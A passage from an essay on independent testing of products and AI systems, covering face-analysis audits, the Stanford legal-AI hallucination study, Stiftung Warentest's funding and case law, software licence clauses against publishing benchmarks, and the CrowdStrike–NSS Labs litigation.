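This is strong evidence that naming products affects demand and that a prompt correction can reverse the effect. A manufacturer suing for product disparagement could also use such data to estimate the financial harm from a false rating. However, the retraction had unusual advantages. One news database held 118 articles about it, against 51 about the original report, and the magazine gave readers a simple reason to ignore the results. An AI evaluator that replaces a score and mentions only "methodology updates" in a footnote should not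 expect readers to adjust as quickly.

### The audits of face analysis

The best-known evidence about how AI companies react to being criticized by name comes from two audits of software that guesses whether a face is male or female. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the first, *Gender Shades*, in 2018. The usual test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so an overall accuracy figure could be high even if the software did poorly on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted them by gender and by a skin-type scale that dermatologists use. In spring 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++.

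Before publication they sent each company its own results, with the competitors' names hidden. In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, to the audit. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product got wrong.

| Company | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
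|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5% | 0.0% |

IBM had published an error rate of about 3.5% for its new version on darker-skinned women, measured on a similar set of photographs that it had put together itself. The outside test found a rate almost five times as high. Both figures could be accurate, but customers who saw only IBM's would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

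Amazon objected to the second audit in January 2019. Matt Wood, a manager in its cloud computing division, argued that guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to an identity, which is what police use the software for. He also said that Amazon recommended a confidence threshold of 99% for police work, and that the researchers had not tested the latest version, released in November 2018. Amazon's own test of 12,000 images found no significant difference in gender classification among six ethnic groups.

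Buolamwini replied that she had written to Amazon about its error rates in June 2018, seven months earlier. She accepted that the two tasks differed but pointed out that both depend on analysing faces, so a company with a serious bias in one product should expect people to ask about the other. She also repeated the argument that good overall accuracy can hide a high error rate for one group.

The company was right that the audit did not measure how often Amazon's software would misidentify a suspect, and some news coverage confused that with mislabelling gender. Amazon's other objections were weaker. A threshold for matching identities does not directly affect a gender label, and releasing a new version in November does not make a measurement from August wrong. Amazon could have shown that the new version was better by running it on the same photographs and publishing the result for each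 group. Its own test used ethnic categories instead of the audit's skin types, so outsiders could not compare the two tests.

Naming the companies may have made them improve. In 2018, the three companies named in the first audit all had lower error rates than Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, both overall and on darker-skinned women. Amazon's error rate for those women was close to IBM's and Megvii's in the first audit. IBM also addressed the audit directly when it announced its new version.

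But the design cannot separate the effect of publicity from other causes. Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose the companies at random, and nobody ran these photographs through the Amazon and Kairos products in 2017, so there is no way to know whether those two had improved over the same period. Five companies is also a small sample. The three named companies may already have been working on new versions, and private notice alone might have been enough to prompt the improvements. They also knew what kind of photograph the auditors would use, so they could have improved more on portraits of politicians than on faces in general. The audits make it likely that naming helped, but they give no reliable estimate of how much.

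### The Stanford test of legal research software

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate the American market for legal databases. In 2023 both began selling AI tools for legal research. These tools search a database for relevant documents and pass them to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that the method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

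Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) checked these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* using 202 legal questions, which they wrote or collected and registered in advance so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only the questions that caused errors. They pasted each question into the products by hand and graded the answers themselves. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them.

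The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. The comparison was unfair because Lexis+ AI searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only a collection of how-to guides, templates and checklists. Thomson Reuters's equivalent to Lexis+ AI was Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the "nearly zero" claim had been about the Westlaw product, which the researchers had not tested. A law firm's head of knowledge services put one of the study's example questions to the Westlaw product and got a correct answer.

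Magesh and colleagues tested the wrong product because, they said, Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the right one, which it had not made generally available for research. Thomson Reuters said in *AI on Trial* that the researchers had let it read the study a few days before publication, and that it had then told them about the right product and provided access. The researchers say they received access after the study's first release. Jeffrey Pfeifer of LexisNexis said that the researchers had never contacted his company during the study.

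Thomson Reuters wrote that it was confident a follow-up would be positive. The researchers ran their questions on the Westlaw product between 23 and 27 May and finished a revised paper on 3 June. In the table below, "incomplete" means that the product refused to answer or answered without supporting citations.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
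| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

The objection that the first version tested the wrong product was correct, but the right product hallucinated almost twice as often. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported one possible explanation, that Westlaw's answers were longer and so had more room for mistakes. They averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. The gap of 16 percentage points over 202 questions is nearly four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

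The ranking also depends on the denominator, as did the 59% hallucination rate of GPT-6.2 Astra. Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the last column because it left so many questions unanswered. If only accurate and hallucinated answers count, its hallucination rate is 17 ÷ 37, or about 46%, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. Readers can calculate these rates because all three columns were published.

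Thomson Reuters replied to the revised study that the Westlaw product had been about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. Two lawyers had graded each answer to hundreds of real customer questions, and a more senior lawyer had settled disagreements. The company thought the Stanford set contained types of question that its customers rarely asked. The researchers accepted that their questions were not a representative sample. They had made them hard on purpose to find out whether the companies had really solved hallucination. Hard questions are a fair test of a claim of "nearly zero", but they do not show how often the product will fail in a law firm's normal week. Thomson Reuters's figure might have shown that, but the company's reply did not include the questions or the grading rules, so nobody outside the company could check it.

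While the unfair comparison stood, LexisNexis advertised in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its product gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters' product, although the study was generally sceptical of both companies' claims.

### When vendors can withdraw

Later tests of legal software let vendors decide whether to take part. The testing company Vals AI published its first legal report in February 2025, evaluating products from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that LexisNexis had opted out. The February report covered tasks such as summarising documents and left legal research for later.

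In October, for the research test in *VLAIR* (2025), Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, and compared their answers with those of lawyers. All four products did better than the lawyers and scored within four points of one another. Alexi said in a press release that its accuracy was 80%, against 71% for the lawyers. These scores don't measure how much the industry had improved since the Stanford study, because the products, questions and grading rules were all different.

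The largest companies were missing from Vals AI's legal research benchmark. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had not opted in, and that vLex had agreed to take part but withdrew before Vals published the final results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals AI Legal Research Eval* (2025) likewise reported that at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results made public.

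Letting companies withdraw after a test can make a whole industry look better than it is. Suppose six products score 80, 78, 76, 60, 55 and 50, for an average of 66.5. If the bottom three withdraw, the published average is 78. Vals's results could mislead readers in this way about the products most lawyers use, even if every published score was accurate. An evaluator that has to allow such withdrawals should at least name the companies that left and say whether they had seen their scores.

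### How much notice to give

If Thomson Reuters offered access before publication, as it says, the Stanford researchers could have produced a fair comparison from the start and avoided most of the first argument by waiting about two weeks. They needed only five days to run the Westlaw test and another week to revise the paper. But waiting might have achieved nothing if the company gave access only because the study had embarrassed it. An evaluator can deal with both possibilities by telling the company which product and version it has tested, offering to test a better one if the company provides it by a certain date, and publishing on that date whatever happens.

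Notice is useful only if it includes enough detail for the recipient to find a mistake. Consumers Union gave NHTSA the sled data, which settled the dispute over speed within two weeks of publication. A summary of which seats had failed would not have revealed the error. For an AI test, the equivalent data would be a sample of questions with full responses and grades, along with the settings. The company can then reply, and the evaluator can print the reply beside the result without giving the company a veto.

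The report should also state the exact version tested and the dates of the test. LexisNexis, like Amazon, answered its critics by pointing to a newer version, which it had released in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing the old one. Because Magesh and colleagues had published their test dates, readers could see that the result was accurate for the older version but might not hold for the newer one.

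### Releasing the questions without spoiling the test

Outsiders can check a test properly only if they can see the questions. They may find a wrong reference answer or, like the law firm employee who tried Westlaw, get a different result. But AI developers train models on text from the internet, so if the questions and answers are online, a later model may have memorised them and score well without being any better at the task. A developer can also correct the specific errors in a report without fixing the general weakness. Crash tests of child seats do not have this problem, because publishing the details does not make an existing seat stronger.

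When Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) published *Hallucination-Free?* in a journal, they compromised by releasing half of their data and keeping back a random half for future tests. This guards against models learning the questions from the public web, but it protects less against the companies in the study. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had already received all of them, because the researchers could test the products only by typing in the questions.

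Keeping a random half of the questions private also lets evaluators check for memorisation, because a product that has learned the public questions should do better on them than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis compared the two halves of its factual test and found almost no difference on average. But the check needs a large test. With 101 questions in each half, a product that gets about 50% right could show a gap of up to 14 percentage points by chance, so a small amount of cheating would go unnoticed. The margin would be under four points with 1,500 questions in each half.

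The private half of the questions still requires some trust, because a company accused of failing them cannot see them. An evaluator can show them to an outside expert whom both sides accept, or release them once it has written replacements. Before testing begins, it can also publish a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. When the evaluator releases the file, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the questions have not changed.

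## Stiftung Warentest: a tester founded by the state

The German government founded Stiftung Warentest, Germany's best-known product tester, in 1964. It tests goods and services ranging from mattresses to insurance and grades most of them from "very good" to "poor". It consults industry experts before every comparative test and sends manufacturers the test plan. Consumers Union decided to consult such experts on major new tests only after its child seat error. German courts give Stiftung Warentest wide freedom, but unlike US courts in actual malice cases, they also ask whether it tested competently.

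### From federal grants to an endowment

Chancellor Konrad Adenauer announced plans for neutral product testing in 1962. Two years later the federal government set up Stiftung Warentest as a foundation under private law, so that it would not be part of a ministry. Its magazine, *test*, first appeared in 1966. The foundation doesn't sell advertising in its publications, and the government paid it a yearly grant to make up for the lost income.

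An endowment, a fund whose investment income helps to pay for the work, has since replaced the grant. According to Stiftung Warentest's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023), the grant had been as high as €5.5 million a year in the previous decade, roughly a tenth of the foundation's income, and ended with a payment of €490,000 in 2023. By then the endowment had reached its full €180 million.

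| Source of income, 2023 | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The magazine *test* | 23.0 | 35.6% |
| The magazine *Finanztest* | 14.3 | 22.1% |
| Website | 8.3 | 12.9% |
| Investments | 6.9 | 10.7% |
| Licences to advertise with test results | 5.7 | 8.9% |
| Books | 4.7 | 7.3% |
| Federal grant | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| Other | 1.1 | 1.7% |

Readers therefore supplied 78% of the income, so the foundation now resembles Consumers Union more than its origins suggest. But it still needs the endowment. Investment income turned what would have been a €3.1 million loss in 2023 into a €3.7 million surplus. The foundation added €5.3 million to a reserve meant to preserve the endowment's value, so it had to draw on other reserves.

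Average sales of *Test* fell from 438,000 copies an issue in 2014 to 312,000 in 2023. Website revenue more than doubled over the same period, but about 70% of visits to the site came from unpaid search results. If people start asking a chatbot which vacuum cleaner to buy, the foundation could lose many of those visits, even if the chatbot's answer relies on the foundation's tests.

Licence fees are the income hardest to reconcile with independence. The foundation charges companies to use its ratings in advertisements, whereas Consumers Union went to court to keep its own ratings out of them. Until 2013 companies could use the foundation's logo without a contract, and some put it on products the foundation had never tested or quoted outdated results. A licence now costs from €11,300 for one year to €65,200 for three years including television and cinema. A separate organisation, RAL, signs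 the contracts and looks for misuse.

This arrangement gives the foundation more control over advertising than Consumers Union had over Regina's commercials. But companies have little reason to advertise a bad grade, so a more generous tester could sell more licences. Using RAL keeps the testers out of the negotiations, though the foundation still receives the money. An AI evaluator that licensed its rankings to developers would also have this conflict of interest, and it would probably be worse because a handful of companies would buy most of the licences.

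### How government and industry take part

An executive director runs the foundation, supervised by a government-appointed administrative council. A board of trustees, made up in equal thirds of consumers, suppliers and neutral members, advises both. *Spielraum der Industrie bei Waren- und Dienstleistungstests der Stiftung Warentest*, a 2011 guide from the Federation of German Industries (BDI), explains that the trustees can propose tests, suggest changes to planned ones and object to them. It urges companies to send the industry trustees precise objections in good time.

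Each comparative test also has its own expert committee, with members from the same three groups. The committee discusses which products to include, which properties matter to buyers, how to measure them and how to present the results. Members have a duty of confidentiality. Both bodies only advise, so industry can use them to influence a test but not to block it.

A typical product test goes through these steps:

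1. The foundation surveys the market, sets its selection criteria and buys samples in shops.
2. It drafts a test programme, discusses it with the expert committee, settles it and sends it to the manufacturers.
3. It hires an independent laboratory, which carries out the measurements.
4. It tells each manufacturer the objective data measured for its product.
5. It turns the measurements into grades and decides how much each one counts.
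6. Staff check the report against the results before publication.

The fourth step lets a manufacturer dispute a measurement before the foundation assigns a grade. Thomson Reuters, by contrast, saw Magesh and colleagues' first study of legal software after it was finished. An AI evaluator could follow the foundation's approach by sending the developer the responses and scores but not the planned ranking. Sending the test programme in advance is riskier for AI, because a developer can adjust a hosted model in the weeks before a test, while a manufacturer cannot easily redesign a lawnmower that is already in the shops. The evaluator could instead describe the skills and scoring rules without revealing the questions.

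In 2023 the foundation spent €30.8 million on staff and €7.3 million on outside testing and other direct costs of its investigations. It completed 133 product tests, 72 tests of services and 143 market surveys and shorter reports that year.

### The ski-binding judgment

The main German precedent concerns ski safety bindings, which release the boot in a fall. In November 1969 *test* published a comparison of them, and a leading German manufacturer sued to stop the foundation from distributing it further. The company argued that there were no settled scientific principles for judging bindings, that the foundation had tested with limited means and departed from its original programme, and that its selection of products was not representative.

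The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, ruled for the foundation on 9 December 1975. As BDI summarises the judgment, a product test has to meet three requirements:

- **Neutrality.** The tester must not favour one supplier. A company that rigs a comparison to help its own product may also break competition law.
- **Expertise.** The tester must choose reasonable methods, apply them competently and treat the suppliers fairly.
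- **An effort to be correct.** The tester must try to get an objectively correct result, but the result does not have to be correct.

A tester that meets these requirements has wide discretion over what to measure and how to weigh it. Its methods and conclusions need only be defensible, meaning that a reasonable expert could argue for them. The court feared that comparative testing would otherwise cease, because any maker of a badly rated product can find some choice to attack. But it held that deliberate misjudgements and a deliberately one-sided choice of products are unlawful.

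The same court applied this standard in a 1987 case about garden shredders. The foundation had graded one company's machines "poor" overall because they failed on safety, regardless of their other qualities. The court ruled against the company, holding that industry standards do not bind the foundation and that it may set stricter requirements. In a 1998 case about diet products, a Berlin court added that a test can be stricter than the law if the report explains why.

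An AI evaluator could rely on these rulings when a developer complains that its model meets every legal requirement, or that one serious safety failure should not determine the whole grade. A ruling in the Bavarian state database, Gesetze Bayern (2023), applies the same standard to comparative tests in general, not only to the foundation's. The court dismissed the claim and ordered the plaintiff to pay the costs, as the loser of a German lawsuit normally must.

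### How the German test differs from actual malice

German and US law both protect some honest mistakes, but German courts look at the quality of the work, while the US actual malice rule concerns whether the publisher knew or suspected that a statement was false.

| Issue | German standard for product tests | US actual malice rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | Lawful if the tester worked properly and tried to be correct | Protected unless the tester knew it was false or had serious doubts |
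| Careless work | Can make the report unlawful | Not enough by itself |
| Bias | Breaks the requirement of neutrality | Only evidence of what the tester knew |
| Disputed method | Lawful if defensible | Not enough by itself |
| Who benefits | Testers, whichever company sues | Testers sued by public figures, and often those sued over products |
| Honest but false statement of fact | A court can forbid it; damages generally require fault | The plaintiff loses |

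The American cases might have gone differently in Germany. A German court that read Arnold Seligson's sentence about wandering instruments as a statement of fact could have ordered Consumers Union to stop repeating it without deciding whether he knew it was false. In the Suzuki case, the editor's wish for someone to "roll this car" would have seriously weakened a defence based on neutrality. The change to the test course would have been easier to defend, because the ski-binding company had also complained of a departure from the original programme and lost.

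The child seat test shows the largest difference between American and German law. The wrong sled speed was an honest error, so an American manufacturer that had to prove actual malice would probably have lost. In Germany it could have argued that the test was not done competently.

A careless AI evaluator is better off in the United States, but a careful one may still prefer the German rule, because it can defend itself with evidence of good work. It does not have to hand over years of internal messages to show what its staff believed, since Germany has no general discovery of the American kind.

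### The injunction over Ritter Sport's flavouring

BDI wrote in 2011 that no court had ever issued a final order for the foundation to pay damages. It also thought that false statements of fact would rarely be an issue, because German courts treat comparative test results as opinion. The foundation lost two cases over such statements in 2014.

The better-known case began when the foundation graded Ritter Sport's whole-hazelnut chocolate "poor" in the December 2013 issue of *test*. The laboratory had found piperonal, a flavouring with a scent like vanilla. The label listed only natural flavouring, and the foundation concluded that this was misleading because manufacturers made piperonal chemically. Ritter replied that its supplier, Symrise, had guaranteed the flavouring was natural.

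A Munich court barred the foundation from repeating the claim and confirmed the injunction in January 2014. The Higher Regional Court in Munich upheld it that September. The judges thought readers would believe the laboratory had detected an artificial flavouring. In fact, it had detected only piperonal, and the foundation had inferred how the supplier made it. The foundation accepted the ruling instead of pursuing a full trial.

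Stiftung Warentest's discretion in grading did not protect it here, because whether a factory made a flavouring from plants is a question of fact. AI evaluators often make similar inferences. Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark's public questions and 60% on its private ones. An evaluator can safely publish both scores and say that memorisation would explain the gap. But if it writes that the developer trained the model on the public questions, it is claiming that something happened inside the company that it has not observed.

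The second case concerned the foundation's warning list of dubious investments. According to LHR, the law firm that won the case, the same Munich court issued a temporary injunction in December 2014 because the foundation had wrongly stated in one company's entry that prosecutors were investigating the people responsible. Breaking the order could have cost the foundation up to €250,000.

### Pyrexx and the faulty smoke-detector test

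The smoke-detector maker Pyrexx has gone further and asked for damages. The foundation graded one of the company's detectors "poor" in a 2020 test. Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026), a commentary in the security industry's trade press, reports that the foundation withdrew the grade years later because unsuitable test conditions had put the product at a disadvantage. By then Pyrexx had lost revenue and customers' trust.

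On 23 April 2026 the Berlin newspaper taz reported that the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt had held the foundation liable for the consequences of the faulty test. Euro Security describes this as liability in principle. In a German ruling of that kind, the court finds that the defendant owes something and normally leaves the sum for a later decision.

The court limited the foundation's liability to its own mistakes, excluding those of outside laboratories. The foundation writes the test programme, chooses the laboratory and evaluates its report, so it would probably be liable for specifying unsuitable conditions or ignoring an implausible result, but it would not be liable for a technician's error it could not have noticed. The limit keeps the risk manageable for testers, but a manufacturer may have to pursue a laboratory with which it has no contract. AI evaluators that run their own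 tests would not benefit from this limit.

*Frankfurt Higher Regional Court*, a summary by the law firm MTR Legal, describes a stricter rule under which a test method must be "error-free". That rule would contradict the ski-binding judgment, which required only competent work and an honest effort to be correct. The stricter reading is probably wrong, because a regional court cannot overturn a precedent of the Federal Court of Justice, and Euro Security's account ties liability to the foundation's own misconduct. But the case shows that a German tester can owe money for a careless mistake.

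Correcting the grade did not end the dispute, because several years of lost sales had already built up. Consumers Union, by contrast, had withdrawn its child seat ratings within two weeks. An AI evaluator should therefore investigate a specific complaint quickly, even if it seems weak. It may also need reserves. The foundation had €11.3 million in general reserves at the end of 2023, which could absorb a moderate damages award that few small nonprofits could cover.

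### What an AI evaluator could copy

Some of the foundation's methods would suit chatbots with little change. It tests advice by sending trained people to pose as ordinary customers. In 2023 it did this with services that help parents apply for a state allowance. It also retested digital insurance brokers, found that their advice had hardly improved since its earlier criticism, and recommended the apps only to people who already understood insurance. Testers could put the same cases to several chatbots and grade the answers in the same way.

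The endowment would be harder to copy. The foundation's investments earned about 3.3% in 2023. At that rate, an evaluator that wanted to spend €5 million a year without selling anything would need about €150 million, and more to keep up with inflation. Governments and a few philanthropists could provide that much. An endowment has an advantage over a yearly grant because the donor pays before seeing any results it might dislike.

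The German government still has some influence over Stiftung Warentest despite the endowment, because it appoints the people who supervise the director. This arrangement works only if ministers choose competent supervisors and then leave the results alone. They have little reason to interfere with a test of vacuum cleaners, but they might have more reason to interfere with a test of AI models if a ministry had just bought the one that did worst or the government was promoting its developer as a national champion. An AI evaluator founded by a state would need stronger safeguards than the German foundation has, such as fixed terms for supervisors and some supervisors whom the government does not appoint.

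## Software licences that forbid publishing test results

Stiftung Warentest can buy a lawnmower without promising the manufacturer anything, but a customer who installs software usually has to accept a licence. Since the 1980s, many vendors have included a benchmark clause in their licences, which lets them sue for breach of contract if a customer publishes test results without their approval, even if the results are accurate.

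### David DeWitt's database tests

In 1981 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was finishing an experimental database system with his colleagues and wanted to measure its speed. DeWitt recalled in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that existing tests each imitated one application, which made their results hard to interpret. He, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill therefore wrote a general test that timed a fixed set of queries on artificial data. They ran it on several databases and published the results, naming each database.

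Oracle's database was very slow. Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, quotes DeWitt as recalling that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned the head of his department and said, "You have to fire this guy," but the university did not fire him. Michael Stonebraker, who had helped create the competing database Ingres, also phoned to complain, according to Cube's *DeWitt Clause, or Can You Benchmark a Database*, but he and DeWitt remained friends. Luu, in *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking*, repeats a rumour that Ellison also stopped Oracle from hiring Wisconsin graduates.

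Oracle then added a term to its licence that barred users from publishing benchmarks without its approval. Other vendors copied the term, though DeWitt told Dyck that IBM was an exception. People in the industry still call it the DeWitt clause. *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003) listed Microsoft, Oracle and Sybase among the major database vendors that used one.

Vendors could often keep test results from being published without going to court. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) described news reports of independent testers who gave in to threats. Some publications had left products out of comparisons because the manufacturer refused to supply a copy and then cited the clause in its customers' licences. Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* called the clauses a major impediment to database research.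 Several researchers had considered challenging them in court, but none had.

### The vendors' own benchmark council

Engineers inside the industry also worried about lawyers. In 1985 Jim Gray of the computer maker Tandem and about 25 others proposed a set of tests that included "debit/credit", which imitated bank transactions. They published the proposal under the name "Anon et al." to avoid needing approval from five companies' lawyers, as Gray (1999) recalled in *Benchmarking Database Systems A Systematic Approach*.

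Vendors soon used the debit/credit benchmark to advertise against each other. DeWitt and Levine, in *Not just correct, but correct and fast*, credit this "benchmark war" with dramatic improvements in database speed. It also led vendors to set up the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988, because each had been running the test in its own way. To publish a TPC result, a vendor must follow a detailed specification, have an independent auditor check the work, and release a full report of the hardware, software, settings and price. Competitors can challenge the result.

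These rules made the figures much easier to compare and check. But the vendor still chooses which system to test, pays for the test, can have its engineers spend months tuning the system, and can keep a bad score to itself. Buyers could therefore see the speeds Oracle reported for its own database, but the benchmark clause kept them from seeing what an outside tester such as DeWitt had measured.

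Audited figures could mislead too. IT Market Strategy's *Additional Caveats Obscure Oracle’s TPC Benchmark* (2009) compared the prices behind two results. IBM's price included permanent licences and round-the-clock support, while Oracle's was based on a cheaper three-year licence and a support plan without telephone help. Critics also complained of "benchmark specials", such as code a vendor added to its database just to speed up a test's known tasks.

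### New York's case against Network Associates

Network Associates sold McAfee antivirus software and a firewall called Gauntlet. It printed "rules and regulations" on its disks and download page that forbade customers from disclosing benchmark results or publishing reviews without its consent. In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion compared Gauntlet with five other firewalls, apparently after the company had refused permission. Gauntlet did badly, and the company protested, quoting its rules.

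New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated Network Associates and took it to court. According to eWEEK, Consumers Union supported him. In her January 2003 ruling, which FindLaw publishes as *People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, Judge Marilyn Shafer considered whether the wording could deceive customers. New York law did not require proof that any customer had been misled. She did not decide whether a vendor may forbid reviews.

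She found that it could. The notice on the disk referred customers to the licence agreement in the box, which was by its own terms the entire contract and contained no ban on reviews. A customer who read both could reasonably conclude that the "rules and regulations" came from the government or some other outside authority.

Shafer ordered Network Associates to stop selling software with this wording and to state under oath how many copies it had sold. Spitzer wanted a penalty of 50 cents per copy, but Shafer left the amount open until the company had counted them. She also required the company to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before restricting the publication of tests again. It had told Spitzer's office in September 2001 that it no longer used the clause, but his lawyers produced a licence printed that month with a similar restriction. Network Associates objected that the notice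 requirement would violate its freedom of speech.

The ruling has limited reach because Shafer sat in a trial court, so other judges did not have to follow her, and because her reasoning depended on the mismatch between the disk and the licence. A vendor could avoid the problem by putting the ban in the licence. FindLaw's 2003 analysis advised vendors to make their documents consistent.

### Does the Consumer Review Fairness Act protect professional testers?

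The US *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016* voids any term in a "form contract" that restricts a customer from reviewing the product, and makes it illegal to offer such a contract. Protected reviews include a "performance assessment", which fits a benchmark well. The Federal Trade Commission and state officials can enforce the law.

However, the Consumer Review Fairness Act protects only reviews by "an individual" on whom a seller has imposed a form contract without a real chance to negotiate it. A testing organisation normally accepts a licence in its own name, and in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) the Supreme Court read "individual" in a different law to mean a human being. ZwillGen's *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms* concludes that the Act probably does not cover contracts between businesses. Mitchell (2021), in *Specifically Regulating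 Standardized Contracting*, is less sure, but he thinks the Act does not cover negotiated contracts and may forbid benchmark clauses in licences that customers accept online without negotiating.

Professional testers therefore cannot count on this law. A researcher who pays for an ordinary account in her own name has the best argument that it protects her, though the company could reply that she was acting for her employer. An evaluator that negotiated its access has almost no argument. The law also lets companies forbid the disclosure of trade secrets and some confidential business information, and it does not stop them from suing for defamation or dropping a critical reviewer as a customer.

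### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a report

NSS Labs, a company in Austin, Texas, tested security products privately for vendors and published comparisons of competing products, which it sold to businesses. In April 2016 the security company CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to run private tests of Falcon, CrowdStrike's software for detecting attacks on computers. CrowdStrike complained that the work was poor and that the tests had, for example, treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. While the two companies were discussing a third round of testing, NSS Labs announced that it would also include Falcon in a public comparison. CrowdStrike refused to take part, and NSS Labs got a copy of Falcon through another company, Constellation.

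CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on 10 February 2017, four days before NSS Labs was due to present its report at a major security conference, and asked for an emergency order to block it. Judge Gregory Sleet of the US District Court for the District of Delaware refused in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, doubting all three of CrowdStrike's claims.

| Claim | CrowdStrike's argument | Why the judge doubted it |
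|---|---|---|
| Breach of the private test agreement | NSS Labs could not use confidential information from the private test in a public one | He saw no convincing evidence that it had |
| Interference with Constellation's contract | NSS Labs induced Constellation to break terms against sharing Falcon and against "any competitive analysis" | NSS Labs said it had never clicked to accept these terms, and nothing showed that it knew of Constellation's contract |
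| Misuse of trade secrets | NSS Labs improperly obtained Falcon's detection methods | The report covered how well Falcon detected attacks, not how it worked |

NSS Labs may also have failed to return or destroy its private copy of Falcon, but Sleet thought money could compensate CrowdStrike for that. If the report was wrong, CrowdStrike could rebut it publicly. A delay would harm NSS Labs more, because security products change so quickly that nobody would want an old test. He cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act as evidence that the public has an interest in product tests, without deciding whether it protected NSS Labs.

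NSS Labs published its test results the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results*. Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike’s Effort to Block Industry Report Fails* reported that CrowdStrike's Falcon came 12th out of 13 products and received a "caution" rating. The full comparison cost $2,500.

The decision is encouraging for testers, but Sleet ruled only on an emergency request, with little evidence. It also helped NSS Labs that it had obtained Falcon without accepting CrowdStrike's standard terms. An AI evaluator that opens its own account with a developer could not argue that it never agreed to the terms.

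### The retraction

Sleet had described the NSS Labs data as "likely true", but in May 2019 NSS Labs and CrowdStrike settled on confidential terms, and NSS Labs retracted its Falcon results and apologised. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) quotes NSS Labs' statement that the test was incomplete and that "the product was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled", which would make Falcon do worse than its competitors.

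NSS Labs made this retraction to settle a lawsuit, so it is weaker evidence than a voluntary one. But it named a specific fault, and NSS Labs had already acknowledged that part of the test was incomplete. NSS Labs should have left Falcon unrated. It published a rating anyway, and CrowdStrike had to wait more than two years for a correction. Tyz Law Group's *Injunction & Public Apology*, an account by CrowdStrike's lawyers, adds that CrowdStrike later went back to court to enforce the settlement and won an injunction and its legal fees.

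### NSS Labs' antitrust suit

In September 2018, before the settlement, NSS Labs filed an antitrust suit against three security vendors (CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET) and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and testers. NSS Labs alleged that the vendors had agreed to forbid comparative tests in their licences and to boycott laboratories that did not follow AMTSO's new standard.

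AMTSO's standard required testers to show vendors their plans in advance, though it did not prescribe a test method. NSS Labs refused, arguing that vendors would adjust their products to the threats in the test. Vendors outnumbered testers in AMTSO and could outvote them. Shortly after AMTSO adopted the standard in May 2018, a Symantec employee told members by email that his company would not deal with any tester that ignored it.

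The settlement removed CrowdStrike from the case. In August 2019, Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims against the other defendants but allowed NSS Labs to try again. Her order in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation* lists several weaknesses in the complaint. ESET had voted against the standard, and NSS Labs had not alleged that ESET's licences restricted testing. The standard was voluntary. NSS Labs had also not indicated whether Symantec and ESET made up "1% or 100%" of the vendors that might hire it.

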